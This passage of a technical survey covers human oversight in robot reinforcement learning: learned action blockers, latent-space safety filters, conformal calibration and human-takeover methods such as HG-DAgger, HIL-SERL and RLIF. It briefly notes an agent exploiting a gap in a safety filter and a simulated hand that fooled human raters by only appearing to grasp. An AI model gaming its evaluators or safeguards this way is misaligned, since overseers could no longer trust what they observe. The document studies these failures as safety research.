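The model helped the blocker less than Prakash and colleagues suggest. In the four test results they report, their blocker caught an average of 98% of bad actions and the model-free one caught 98.5%, although they write that theirs caught a larger share on average. Their blocker did make fewer needless blocks. After 1,000 labelled steps, 81% of its blocks were correct, compared with 70% for the model-free one. But a test on recorded actions can miss what an agent will do later as it changes. After the same 1,000 steps, their blocker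 caught every bad action in the test set, but the agent still went into the water 22 times during training.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, had people judge dangers that appeared only in a model's predictions. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring a three-dimensional arena while trying not to fall off its edge. A network trained on their recordings learned to generate video of what would follow any series of actions. People then spent ten hours rating generated clips, including some the system chose because it predicted they would get very high or very low ratings. In the arena itself, the agent compared 128 predicted futures at a time and followed the best one.

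This method had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than a standard model-free learner, all of them due to contractors' mistakes. Even in the best case, the standard learner fell off the edge more than 900 times before learning not to. However, the standard learner collected all three apples in the arena, while the safer agent collected two on average. The method also assumes that there are warning signs before danger. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous and leaves hardly any intermediate state for a person to rate.

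### Safety filters on physical robots

In robotics, a *safety filter* is a program that checks each command and overrides it if it would lead to failure. People who train an Atari blocker have to judge whether an action is about to cause harm, but recent learned filters need only labels for images in which the failure has already happened. The filters work backwards from those images to the actions that cause the failure.

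Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a filter for a robot arm that lifts an open bag of Skittles. They recorded 1,300 runs, 150 of them demonstrations in which the arm spilled sweets, and labelled the visible failures by hand. A *world model* trained on the recordings compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how the latent changes after each command. A classifier ℓ(z) then learns to give a negative number when the latent z shows a failure. The filter extends this to the future:

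V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)}

Here z′ is the latent that the world model predicts after action a. V is negative once a failure has happened and at any earlier point where it can no longer be avoided. In a simulated task with two blocks, V turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen. If a command would bring V below a small positive margin, the filter switches to a second policy trained to keep V high.

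A policy trained on bad grasps spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, only one sweet fell out. The improvement is large, but with so few runs, the true failure rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 8% to 55%. The filter did not interfere with a well-trained policy. It also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer.

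The filter's miss rate is available only for a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, because the researchers could compute exactly which states made a collision unavoidable. Their figures imply that the filter classified about 1.4% of unsafe states as safe and 2.7% of safe states as unsafe. The labels in that test came from the simulator. No one can calculate exactly when a bag of sweets can no longer be kept from spilling, so the results on the arm include a rate of spills but no rate of missed dangers.

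The filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, and the model must be trained on examples of failures before it can predict them. Spilling sweets 150 times does little harm, but the same method would be unacceptable if each example injured somebody. The filter also treats actions with uncertain results as safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses this with a filter that steers the robot away from situations unfamiliar to the world model. On a physical arm that pulled blocks from a Jenga tower, the newer filter had a lower failure rate than the earlier one. *When World Models Lie* (2026) presents a filter that adapts to the world model's prediction errors, though both of its case studies are simulations.

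### Putting a cap on missed hazards

Saunders and colleagues set their threshold by trial. Engineers can now use *conformal calibration*, which limits the chance of missing a hazard, meaning an action from which the system cannot recover. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) applies it to filters like the one for the Skittles bag. Engineers collect hazards that were not used in training, and the filter scores how dangerous each one looks. To keep the chance of missing a new hazard to at most 5%, engineers with 199 of these scores set the threshold at the tenth lowest, and the filter blocks any action that scores at least that high.

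A stricter cap needs more examples, at least 99 hazards for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. The 120 catastrophes from Pong could support a cap of about 0.8% at best, and only if the researchers had used none of them for training. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration examples, so an individual filter may do worse. Most importantly, new hazards must come from the same distribution as the old ones. An agent that learns to exploit a gap in the filter, as in Road Runner, violates that condition.

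The cap does not limit how many safe actions the filter refuses. Mootz and colleagues group similar combinations of latent and action into cells. If a cell contains both safe actions and a hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell can stop the hazard only by refusing the safe actions too. For example, if 150 of 1,000 safe actions in the data fall in mixed cells, any such filter that stops every hazard in the data must refuse at least 15% of the safe actions. A real filter can make finer distinctions within a cell, but if the world model gives a safe state and a dangerous one the same latent, no threshold can separate them. In a navigation task, Mootz and colleagues compared three filter designs at the same cap. The one with a separate image encoder, trained only on safety labels, refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

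### Labels from machines

A person or a program still has to supply the labels. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) uses a teacher program that corrects a robot's commands in a simulator, and a student filter learns to make the same corrections from camera images. Because corrections are rare, the student can score well by letting every command through unchanged. The training therefore adds a second task, recognising whether a person is in view. Saunders and colleagues faced the same imbalance in Space Invaders and Road Runner and gave the blocked and allowed examples equal weight.

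Nakamura and colleagues suggested that models trained on images and text could replace their manual labelling. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, 2026) tested eleven such models on 500 images from simulated robot tasks, half of which showed a failure such as a toppled object. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly classified 95.2% of the harmless images but only 56.4% of the failures, so a blocker trained on its labels would learn from data in which more than two in five failures are marked harmless. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught 85.6% of the failures but wrongly flagged 64.4% of the harmless images. Two other models classified every image as harmless.

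Tabbara and colleagues therefore trained their own filters on exact distances from the simulator. Users specify in words what the filter should avoid, such as a milk box or a wine bottle. In a grasping task, the version that used camera images reduced the share of episodes with collisions from 76% to 46%, but the robot's success rate fell from 100% to 40%.

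## Taking over the controls while a robot learns

In a takeover, the supervisor steers the robot out of trouble and then hands control back. This can free a part that the robot has wedged at an angle, while a blocker or safety filter may not, because it acts on one command at a time. The supervisor's recorded commands also show how to recover from a mistake, which ordinary demonstrations seldom do.

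### Why copying fails after a small error

The simplest way for a robot to learn from people is *behavioural cloning*. Engineers record people doing the task and train a policy to predict what they did in each state. Skilled people stay close to a good path, so the recordings contain few examples of states far from it. For instance, a driver who keeps to the middle of the lane never shows how to return from the edge. If a policy trained on this driver drifts towards the edge, it has no examples to follow, so it makes a larger error and drifts further.

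Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how fast these errors can add up. If the copy errs with probability ε at each step in situations like those in the recordings, it can make as many as T²ε errors over a task of T steps. The limit grows with the square of T because the copy can slip at any step, and a single slip can lead to errors at all the steps after it. If ε is 0.1%, the limit is 10 errors in a task of 100 steps, but 1,000 errors in a task of 1,000 steps, which is an error at every step.

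That result concerns separate choices, such as left or right. Robots' commands vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error from copying such commands can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look benign. If the system is unstable, so that small disturbances grow by themselves, no method that learns only from recordings can rule this out. Copying works if the demonstrations vary enough.

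### Asking for corrections where the learner goes

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The algorithm starts with a policy copied from demonstrations. The policy runs, and the supervisor gives the right action for every situation it gets into. A new policy then learns from these answers and the earlier examples, and the cycle repeats. If the copy of the careful driver drifts to the edge of the lane, the next version has examples of how to steer back.

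With enough rounds of DAgger, the extra cost compared with the supervisor is at most about u × T × ε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the supervisor takes over afterwards. If the supervisor can always get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows at most linearly with the length of the task. With u equal to 3 and ε still 0.1%, the limit for 1,000 steps is 3 instead of 1,000. But if a wrong action sends the car over a cliff, even a perfect driver can't recover, so u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again and removes DAgger's advantage.

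### Giving the supervisor full control

DAgger is awkward for people to use. In its simplest form, the learner drives while the supervisor turns a wheel that has no effect. In another version, a weighted random choice at each step determines whose command the car follows. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that both versions make the supervisor's steering less reliable as training data. People steer by watching the effect of their own movements, and a wheel that works only some of the time feels as if it responds late, so they may overcorrect. Both versions also let a partly trained policy control a real car.

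In HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take control and when to return it. The policy drives the car until the supervisor sees it entering an unsafe situation. The supervisor then takes over, brings the car back to safety without interference from the policy, and returns control. Only the steps under human control become training examples.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. The supervisor took over by turning an auxiliary steering wheel and gave control back by pressing a button, while a separate safety driver monitored the car. Every policy started from 10,000 examples of human driving, and DAgger and HG-DAgger then collected up to 10,000 more over five rounds. Over about 5,000 test steps, the behavioural-cloning policy left the road six times and hit one simulated car, DAgger's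 policy left the road once and hit one simulated car, and HG-DAgger's policy did neither. The researchers caution that the test was too short for firm conclusions. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily, while DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the supervisor's commands took effect less often.

The researchers also used the takeovers to identify risky situations. The policy consisted of several networks, and the researchers measured its uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. They averaged the disagreement at the moments of the later takeovers and used this as a threshold. In simulation, the finished policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started above this threshold as when it started below it.

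Kelly and colleagues warn that their method is unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognise an unsafe situation and react to it.

### Preparing a robot for takeovers

The system that trained the memory-card arm is called HIL-SERL, and a lot of later work builds on it. Its predecessor, *SERL* (2024), learned from demonstrations and its own attempts. Luo and colleagues added live corrections and used them for reinforcement learning, whereas Kelly and colleagues trained their system to copy the corrections.

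Preparation starts with training a classifier that rewards the robot for completing the task. A person steers the robot through the task about ten times and presses a button to mark when it is complete. This yields around 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure in about five minutes, enough to train a classifier that is usually more than 95% accurate. If the classifier labels a half-inserted card as a success, the arm can learn to stop there, so the researchers collect more examples of whatever the classifier gets wrong.

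Next, the person records 20 to 30 complete demonstrations, which go into the demonstration buffer, and training starts. The supervisor watches with one hand on a SpaceMouse, a 3D mouse that moves and rotates the arm. When the supervisor moves the mouse, its commands replace the policy's. While one program runs the robot, another updates the networks and periodically sends the robot a new version of the policy.

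### How a correction enters the learning

Steps the policy chose go only into the training run's buffer, while steps under human control also go into the demonstration buffer. Half of every training batch comes from the demonstration buffer, which is much smaller, so each correction is sampled far more often than each step the policy chose. For example, if the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 steps of demonstrations and 1,000 of corrections, and the other buffer holds 32,000 steps, each correction is sampled about 12 times as often.

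Training uses two formulas. The critic learns by reducing the average of

(Q(s, a) − [r + γ · Q̄(s′, a′)])²

which is the squared gap between its estimate and the target described earlier. The bar marks a second copy of the critic that lags behind the first, so that the target doesn't jump with every update. The policy learns by increasing the average of

Q(s, a) + α · H

where a is an action drawn from the policy, H measures how random its choices are, and α sets how much that randomness counts. The second term keeps the arm exploring, and the system adjusts α as training proceeds.

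Neither formula contains a term for matching the supervisor. A correction affects the policy only through the critic, as evidence that a certain movement in a certain state led to success. If the supervisor's recovery was slow or roundabout, the policy can find a better one and keep it. A policy trained with HG-DAgger cannot improve on its examples in this way.

### When a rescue teaches the wrong lesson

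Supervisors of HIL-SERL step in when the arm is heading for a state it can't recover from or keeps repeating something useless. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when the supervisor made specific corrections and otherwise let the arm explore. They warn against repeatedly making long interventions that end in success, because these inflate the critic's estimates and can make training unstable, especially early on.

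The update rule suggests why. Suppose the arm wedges the card at an angle, and the supervisor takes over and inserts it 40 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.97, success from that point is worth about 0.3. The policy might succeed from there only one time in ten by itself, which would make the value about 0.03. But the buffer contains only the supervisor's success from that state, so the critic may also assign a value near 0.3 to the policy's own untested actions there. It would then rate the movement that wedged the card as progress. A short correction that frees the card and leaves the arm to try again gives evidence of what the policy can do by itself.

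Luo and colleagues warn against relying on long takeovers, but they used them at first, because new policies need a lot of help, and shortened them as the arms improved.

### What the corrections achieved

Luo and colleagues trained one- and two-armed robots on tasks that included assembling a computer, a shelf and a car dashboard. To compare reinforcement learning with imitation, they also trained policies with HG-DAgger, using the same number of demonstrations and training attempts and a similar number of interventions. These are five of the ten tasks in that comparison:

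| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success: imitation | Success: HIL-SERL | Time per task: imitation | Time per task: HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Pressing a cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Car dashboard | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
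| Timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of the ten tasks, while imitation learning had an average success rate of 54%. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for every task except the timing belt, a flexible loop that two arms have to thread over pulleys. Arms trained with HIL-SERL also worked faster than those trained by imitation, because the discount factor makes quicker success worth more.

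A hundred successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence. The test conditions were also narrow. For instance, the memory-card arm started each attempt from a random position within a four-centimetre range, and the researchers did not test their policies in less orderly surroundings.

Another test isolated the value of live corrections by replacing them with more demonstrations, 200 in total. Success fell to 48% on the memory card task and to 0% on the dashboard task. The extra demonstrations did not make up for the lack of help in the situations the robot got itself into.

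Luo and colleagues define the intervention rate as the share of steps in an attempt under human control, averaged over 20 attempts. It fell to zero by the end of training under HIL-SERL, but it did not fall consistently under HG-DAgger, and the takeovers did not necessarily get shorter. Success rates recorded during training can mislead because they count attempts that a person rescued as successes. The intervention rate and the final test without a person are more informative. None of these measures shows how many collisions the supervisors prevented.

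### A whip too fast to correct

In one of the tasks, a robot uses a whip to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower without toppling it. An attempt lasts at most two seconds, and the whip moves too fast for anyone to adjust its path. Luo and colleagues judged live correction impractical and gave the learner 30 demonstrations instead. During training, a person reset the scene by hand and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. After 75 minutes of training, the robot removed the block in all 100 test trials, while a policy that only copied 50 demonstrations succeeded in 8%.

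People can therefore teach a movement that is too fast for them to correct, but they can't stop a bad stroke once it has begun. This is acceptable when the worst result is a fallen tower, but a robot swinging a heavy tool at the same speed would need safeguards that don't depend on human reactions.

### Protection below the policy

Some of that protection comes from the program that turns the policy's commands into motor forces. In tasks that involve contact, the policy sends a target position ten times a second, and an *impedance controller* running 1,000 times a second pulls the arm towards it like a damped spring. The spring's force is its stiffness multiplied by the distance e between the arm and the target. If the policy sets a target deep inside the motherboard, e is large and the arm presses hard enough to break something.

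Luo and colleagues therefore cap e at a fixed distance Δ, a method they took from *SERL*. For example, a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre pushes with 100 newtons towards a target 5 cm away. With a cap of 1 cm, it can't push with more than 20 newtons, whatever the policy commands. The cap also limits the damping force, because e can change by at most 2Δ from one controller cycle to the next. A softer spring would also be gentler, but would make the arm less accurate. After training, the robot assembled a whole computer, which then started up normally.

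In the whipping task and another in which the robot flips an object in a pan, the policy commands forces directly, without this spring. Both tasks require fast movement, which the limit would hinder.

Engineers can also restrict where a robot explores. In Qiao, Ouyang and colleagues' *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), a model trained on images and text marks the target, such as a USB port, in a camera image. A depth camera measures the distance, and a conventional motion planner moves the arm close to the target. The robot uses reinforcement learning with a supervisor only for the final contact, so it doesn't have to explore the whole workspace. But if the model marks the wrong port, the arm will explore the wrong place.

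Between attempts, a scripted movement returns the memory-card arm to its starting position, but a person has to reset the timing belt. *SERL* also supports a second policy that learns to undo the task, so the robot can prepare its own next attempt. These methods work only if the last attempt broke nothing.

### Correcting a policy that already works

HIL-SERL has to learn each task almost from the beginning. Several later systems start with a policy that works some of the time and use takeovers to improve it. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, did this for industrial assembly, in a project by Siemens and the Technical University of Munich. They train a policy to copy 20 demonstrations, freeze it, and add a second policy that adjusts its commands:

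command = frozen policy's action + adjustment

The adjustment starts at zero, so the robot's first movements are those of the imitation policy, not random ones. If the frozen policy moves the arm 3 mm to the right and the supervisor moves it 1 mm to the left, the correct adjustment is 4 mm to the left. The second policy learns both to reproduce such adjustments and to earn reward, so this method brings back some of the copying that HIL-SERL left out. Without this copying, success on an easy task was 20% after 30 minutes, compared with 100% after 8 minutes for the full system.

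The researchers compared their system with HIL-SERL and with imitation alone on a UR5 robot arm. Each online system had 45 minutes to learn each of these tasks:

| Final success rate | Hard peg insertion | Vent lid | Cable, two cameras | Cable, three cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 20 demonstrations | 28% | 44% | 46% | 70% |
| Imitation, 100 demonstrations | 60% | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| HIL-SERL | 94% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
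| Res-HIL | 96% | 100% | 88% | 100% |

In the cable task, the robot must route a cable around a post and then plug it in. HIL-SERL failed completely at this, which shows how much a pretrained policy helps with long tasks when time is short. HIL-SERL might still learn the task with more time, since Luo and colleagues needed six hours for their timing belt task.

Using fewer demonstrations saved little human time. Recording 100 demonstrations of the cable task took about an hour. At that pace, 20 demonstrations take 12 minutes, and 45 minutes of supervised training brings the total to 57 minutes. Iavorskaia and colleagues therefore got a better policy with about the same time at the robot, although the supervisor spent much of it watching.

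In the vent lid task, the robot had to insert one edge of the lid and then the other, because forcing it straight in could damage the parts. HIL-SERL was faster, averaging 2 seconds to Res-HIL's 6, but it pushed the lid in the wrong way in 16% of trials. A reward that checks only whether the lid is in place would count these attempts as successes, so a supervisor has to intervene even when the method appears to work.

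### Larger models and more complicated bodies

Other researchers start from *vision-language-action models*, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a model can carry out a long task but still fail at one step that requires millimetre precision. *EXPO-FT* (2026) begins reinforcement learning once the model succeeds in about 40% of attempts, which may first require further training on demonstrations. The model issues its commands in batches, and the supervisor can replace individual commands without changing the rest of the batch. This is useful because a takeover rarely begins exactly at the start of a batch.

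*BEE* (2026) leaves the large model unchanged and trains a smaller policy to adjust its actions, guided by a prediction of how people would correct them. It reports an average success rate of 91.2%, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other reinforcement learning methods for improving such models. It also needed the fewest interventions in all three physical tasks.

Robot hands with several fingers are harder to supervise than simple grippers. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Bai, Song et al., 2025) says that the extra joints give the policy many more possible actions and make the quality of demonstrations more important. A 3D mouse has no separate control for each finger, so these robots need other equipment. *DexHiL* (2026) combines remote control of a dexterous hand with repeated rounds of takeover and retraining. It learns by imitation and weights the corrections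 separately, so it is closer to HG-DAgger than to HIL-SERL.

A supervisor who takes over a humanoid robot has to coordinate its whole body as well as its hands, often when the robot is already close to failure. *ROVE* (2026) found that these corrections were often hesitant, inefficient or wrong. A policy that copied them would learn those faults, so *ROVE* uses a learned value function to select the movements worth learning from.

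## Turning human reactions into a training signal

Suppose a car that is still learning drives towards a stationary lorry, and the safety driver slams on the brakes just in time. The car's log records the state, the policy's command to keep going, the driver's command to brake, and the moment of the intervention. Engineers could use this record to train the policy to brake in such states, or to avoid whatever led to them. They could also infer only that braking was better than driving on. Alternatively, they could ignore the log and ask the driver to rate the car's approach to the lorry.

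HG-DAgger trains the car to copy the driver. The car then avoids the lorry, but it may keep driving up to lorries at full speed and braking at the last moment, because the driver's commands don't show that it should have slowed down earlier.

### Penalising what led to the intervention

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, start from the observation that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Their method, reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, uses the timing of the intervention as the reward and doesn't assume that the supervisor's action was right. It repeats four steps:

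1. Train the policy on all the data so far with an off-policy algorithm.
2. Run the policy while the supervisor watches and takes over where necessary.
3. Give the step just before each intervention a reward of −1 and every other step a reward of 0.
4. Add all the steps to the data, including those under human control.

The critic then spreads the penalty back to earlier steps. If the car takes ten steps a second and the discount factor is 0.99, driving on is worth about −0.90 one second before the penalised step and −0.74 three seconds before it. Slowing down at that point leads to no intervention and is worth about 0, so the policy learns to slow down.

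This reward contains no information about where the car should go. A car that parked at the kerb would get the highest possible score, 0, unless the supervisor also intervened when it stood still. If the supervisor looks away during a dangerous approach, that approach also gets a 0.

The method therefore assumes that people tend to intervene when the policy is doing badly. Formally, the supervisor compares the value of the policy's action with that of the action they would take. If their own action is better by more than a margin δ, they intervene with a high probability, such as 95%. Otherwise they intervene with the remaining probability, 5%. The supervisor's judgement can be better than their control of the machine, just as a passenger who can't drive may still see that the car is too close to a lorry.

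Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated supervisors of different skill levels. In the table, a score of 100 equals the score of a reference expert. The table includes only the DAgger variants in which the supervisor intervened when the policy's action differed too much from their own.

| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
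| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Two-legged walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 58 |
| Two-legged walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 | 71 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

The imitation methods can match RLIF when the supervisor is good. On the walker, a version of HG-DAgger with random interventions scored 113, slightly more than RLIF. With a poor supervisor, the imitation methods learn the supervisor's faults, while RLIF still does well if the timing of the interventions is informative. The hopper is a partial exception, because RLIF scored 75 there even with random interventions. These carry no information about the policy's mistakes, so something besides timing must have helped.

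The poor supervisors in these simulations acted badly but could still judge well. Results deteriorated when their judgement was worse too. The theory leads to the same conclusion. Apart from an error term that both methods share, DAgger falls short of the best possible policy by at most as much as the supervisor's own actions do. RLIF falls short by at most the smaller of that amount and the shortfall of the policy behind the supervisor's judgement, so it has no advantage when the supervisor both acts and judges badly.

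A real person then supervised a robot arm inserting a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. The arm reached a 100% success rate in 20 minutes, including resets. In a second task, unfolding a piece of cloth, it reached 95% after seven rounds of training. The method suits the cloth task because a person can easily see when the arm goes wrong, whereas it is hard to write a program that recognises progress with something so flexible.

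### Preferring the supervisor's action

An intervention also compares two actions in the same state. The driver chose to brake, and the policy chose to drive on. HACO and PVP, two methods developed largely in driving simulators, put this comparison into the critic and use no task reward. PVP, short for "proxy value propagation", gives the two actions fixed values by reducing

[Q(s, a_h) − B]² + [Q(s, a_n) + B]²

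where a_h is the human's action, a_n the action the policy proposed, and B a positive constant. With B equal to 1, the critic learns to value braking at +1 and driving on at −1. These are called proxy values because they stand in for a reward that nobody has defined.

At every step, the critic also learns from the usual target without the reward, γ · Q(s′, a′), which spreads the proxy values to states where nobody intervened. This can also give high values to steps that were part of a mistake. If braking is worth +1, the step that led the car to emergency braking gets a target of up to 0.99.

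Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, applied the method to real robots in a version called PVP4Real. The system still learns to prefer the supervisor's action, but an added term also makes the policy copy it directly. Training took 2,000 steps at five steps a second, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including overheads.

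A four-wheeled delivery robot learned to drive down a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, using only colour and depth images. The researchers compared it with a policy that copied the same amount of human driving, in 20 trials of each kind:

| Success rate | Copying | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Passing fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Passing a walking person | 45% | 90% |
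| Stopping for a person who suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |

The delivery robot and a four-legged Unitree Go2 also learned to follow a person at a distance of about four metres. The Go2 succeeded in all 20 trials of each of five kinds of movement. One was a sharp turn that no one had made during training. The copying policy failed every trial of that turn because it couldn't recover once it lost sight of the person, which had rarely happened in its recordings.

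Twenty successes out of 20 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14%, which is high for an emergency stop. The real-world trials also had no comparison with HG-DAgger. Part of the improvement may come from corrections in the robot's own mistaken states, which HG-DAgger also collects, rather than from the proxy values.

### Ratings and comparisons

Older methods ask people to judge behaviour without taking control. In TAMER, introduced in 2009, a person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval. A model learns to predict these ratings, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Because people need time to react, the method spreads each rating over several recent steps. A driver's disapproval after the near miss would therefore count against the commands leading up to it as well as the last command before the signal.

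People also change their standards. An instructor may praise a beginner for staying in the lane and say nothing once it has become routine. If the agent treated the ratings as an ordinary reward, it would learn from the silence that staying in the lane had lost its value. COACH (2017) instead treats a rating as a judgement of whether the action was better or worse than the agent's usual behaviour, so silence means the agent should carry on as before.

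Comparisons avoid the need for a consistent scale. A person sees two short clips and picks the better one, and a reward model learns to explain the choices. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Here R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips. Suppose clip A shows the car braking hard at the last moment and clip B shows it slowing down early. If the untrained model assigns a total of 2 to A and 1 to B, it predicts that the driver will prefer A with a probability of 73%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the driver's actual choice. If the driver picks B, the loss is −ln(0.27), or about 1.3, compared with 0.3 if the driver picks A. Training on the choice of B reduces this loss by raising the reward for B and lowering it for A. The predicted probability depends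 only on the difference between the totals, so the driver doesn't have to rate either clip on its own.

The reward model learns what looks good to the person, which may not be what is good. In an early experiment that OpenAI described in 2017, people watched video of a simulated hand and judged how well it grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge. A contact sensor would also have caught the error, but the people judging had only the video.

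The recent robot-arm systems described here seldom use ratings or comparisons of whole clips. Most get their task reward from a classifier that recognises success and take their comparisons from interventions, which requires no extra effort from the supervisor. Each takeover provides two actions for the same state, one the person preferred and one they rejected. This works only if the person's action was better.

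### How good people's corrections are

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that is true. Eight people with teleoperation experience supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. The researchers separately trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value function to score the human's action and the robot's.

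The human's action had the higher value in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, compared with 50% expected by chance. A takeover can still help if some of its commands are poor, so the researchers also scored whole takeovers. In 83% of them the robot advanced more slowly than the reference policy would have, and in 30% it ended up further from the goal.

When the only reward comes at the end of a task, an action's value can also be converted into the number of steps left until success. By this measure, people's corrections left the robot with an average of 3.16 times as many steps as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times for complete demonstrations. The same kind of operator therefore does worse when taking over partway through a movement they didn't start than when doing the whole task.

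These scores depend on a learned value function, which may undervalue a good approach that the reference policy rarely used. In the study, for instance, people sometimes steered towards a grasp from the left when the robot was learning one from the right. Both grasps could work, but a robot that copied the corrections would get examples of two incompatible plans.

The study also challenges the usual assumptions about when people intervene. RLIF's simulated supervisors react to the quality of the current action, but in the human data that quality was nearly the same whether or not the person intervened. People tended to take over after the robot had stopped making progress or had lost ground for several steps. A model based on progress over the last nine steps found 61% of the interventions in new data, compared with 45% for a model based on the current action. However, only 17.5% of the moments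 the progress model flagged were actual interventions. The instructions may have shaped the result, because participants were told to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress.

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* that the reliability of people operating real robots varies within a single task. Operators picked up a decorative knot in much the same way each time, but their movements varied widely when they hung it on a small hook. A robot trained with HG-DAgger improved at first, but its success rate fell to 40% as it collected more of these inconsistent corrections. In another task, pushing a T-shaped block, a skilled operator needed 99 steps on average and an unskilled one needed 125.

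In *ROVE*, an operator wearing a motion-capture suit and headset has to match the paused humanoid robot's pose before taking over, and even skilled operators need time to adjust. The study tested two tasks, wiping a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster. On both, the robot performed worse after being trained with HG-DAgger to copy these hesitant corrections than it did before receiving any.

### Copying people where they are consistent

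Zhao and colleagues use the consistency of the operator as a guide to when imitation is safe. One network learns to predict the human's average action in each state, h(s), and how much the human's actions vary there. The policy π then learns by reducing

[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) · ‖π(s) − h(s)‖²] / (λ(s) + 1)

The first term favours actions that the critic rates highly, and the second penalises distance from the human's action. Imitation gets 80% of the total weight when λ is 4 and 20% when λ is 0.25. In each state, λ rises if the policy strays further from the human's action than a set tolerance, and falls otherwise. The tolerance is larger where the human's actions vary more, so the robot copies how people pick up the knot but has more freedom in how it hangs it.

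Replacing λ with a constant 0.5 gave an equally fast start on one task, but performance dropped later as more imperfect corrections came in. The method, called SiLRI, can also fail when people make consistent mistakes. A driver who always brakes too late would produce very regular data, and SiLRI would keep the policy close to that data.

### Finding the stretch to blame

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) presents PACT, a method designed to correct the inflated value that a long human takeover can give to the mistake before it. A small model trained on 20 demonstrations estimates from camera images how much of the task is complete. If the estimate drops before a takeover, PACT marks the period from the drop until progress resumes or the person takes over.

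PACT then compares the critic's values for the two actions at the takeover. If the critic values the robot's action at 0.6 and the human's at 0.4, PACT assumes the critic is overestimating by 0.2. It subtracts up to that amount from the targets in the marked stretch, with the largest deductions at the end, where the steps are most likely to have caused the intervention. RLIF always deducts 1 for a single step, whereas PACT deducts nothing if the critic already values the human's action more highly.

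Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same disagreement. Their policy moves towards the human's action and away from the rejected one, and a gate between 0 and 1 sets how strongly. The gate learns to match

1 / (1 + e^−[Q(s, human's action) − Q(s, policy's current action)])

When the critic rates the policy's current action above the human's, OHP-RL reduces the influence of the human's advice because the robot may have learned to do better. PACT assumes in the same case that the human is right and the critic is wrong.

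Which assumption is better depends on how good the correction was. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, the human's action was no better than the robot's in about 30% to 48% of corrections. In those cases, PACT could penalise the critic for being right. Early in training, when the critic's estimates are little better than guesses, OHP-RL could discount good advice, though its gate limits that risk. The task reward is at most 1, so the two values can hardly differ by more than 1, and the gate's target stays between roughly 0.27 and 0.73. The advice therefore always keeps some influence in the states where people gave it.

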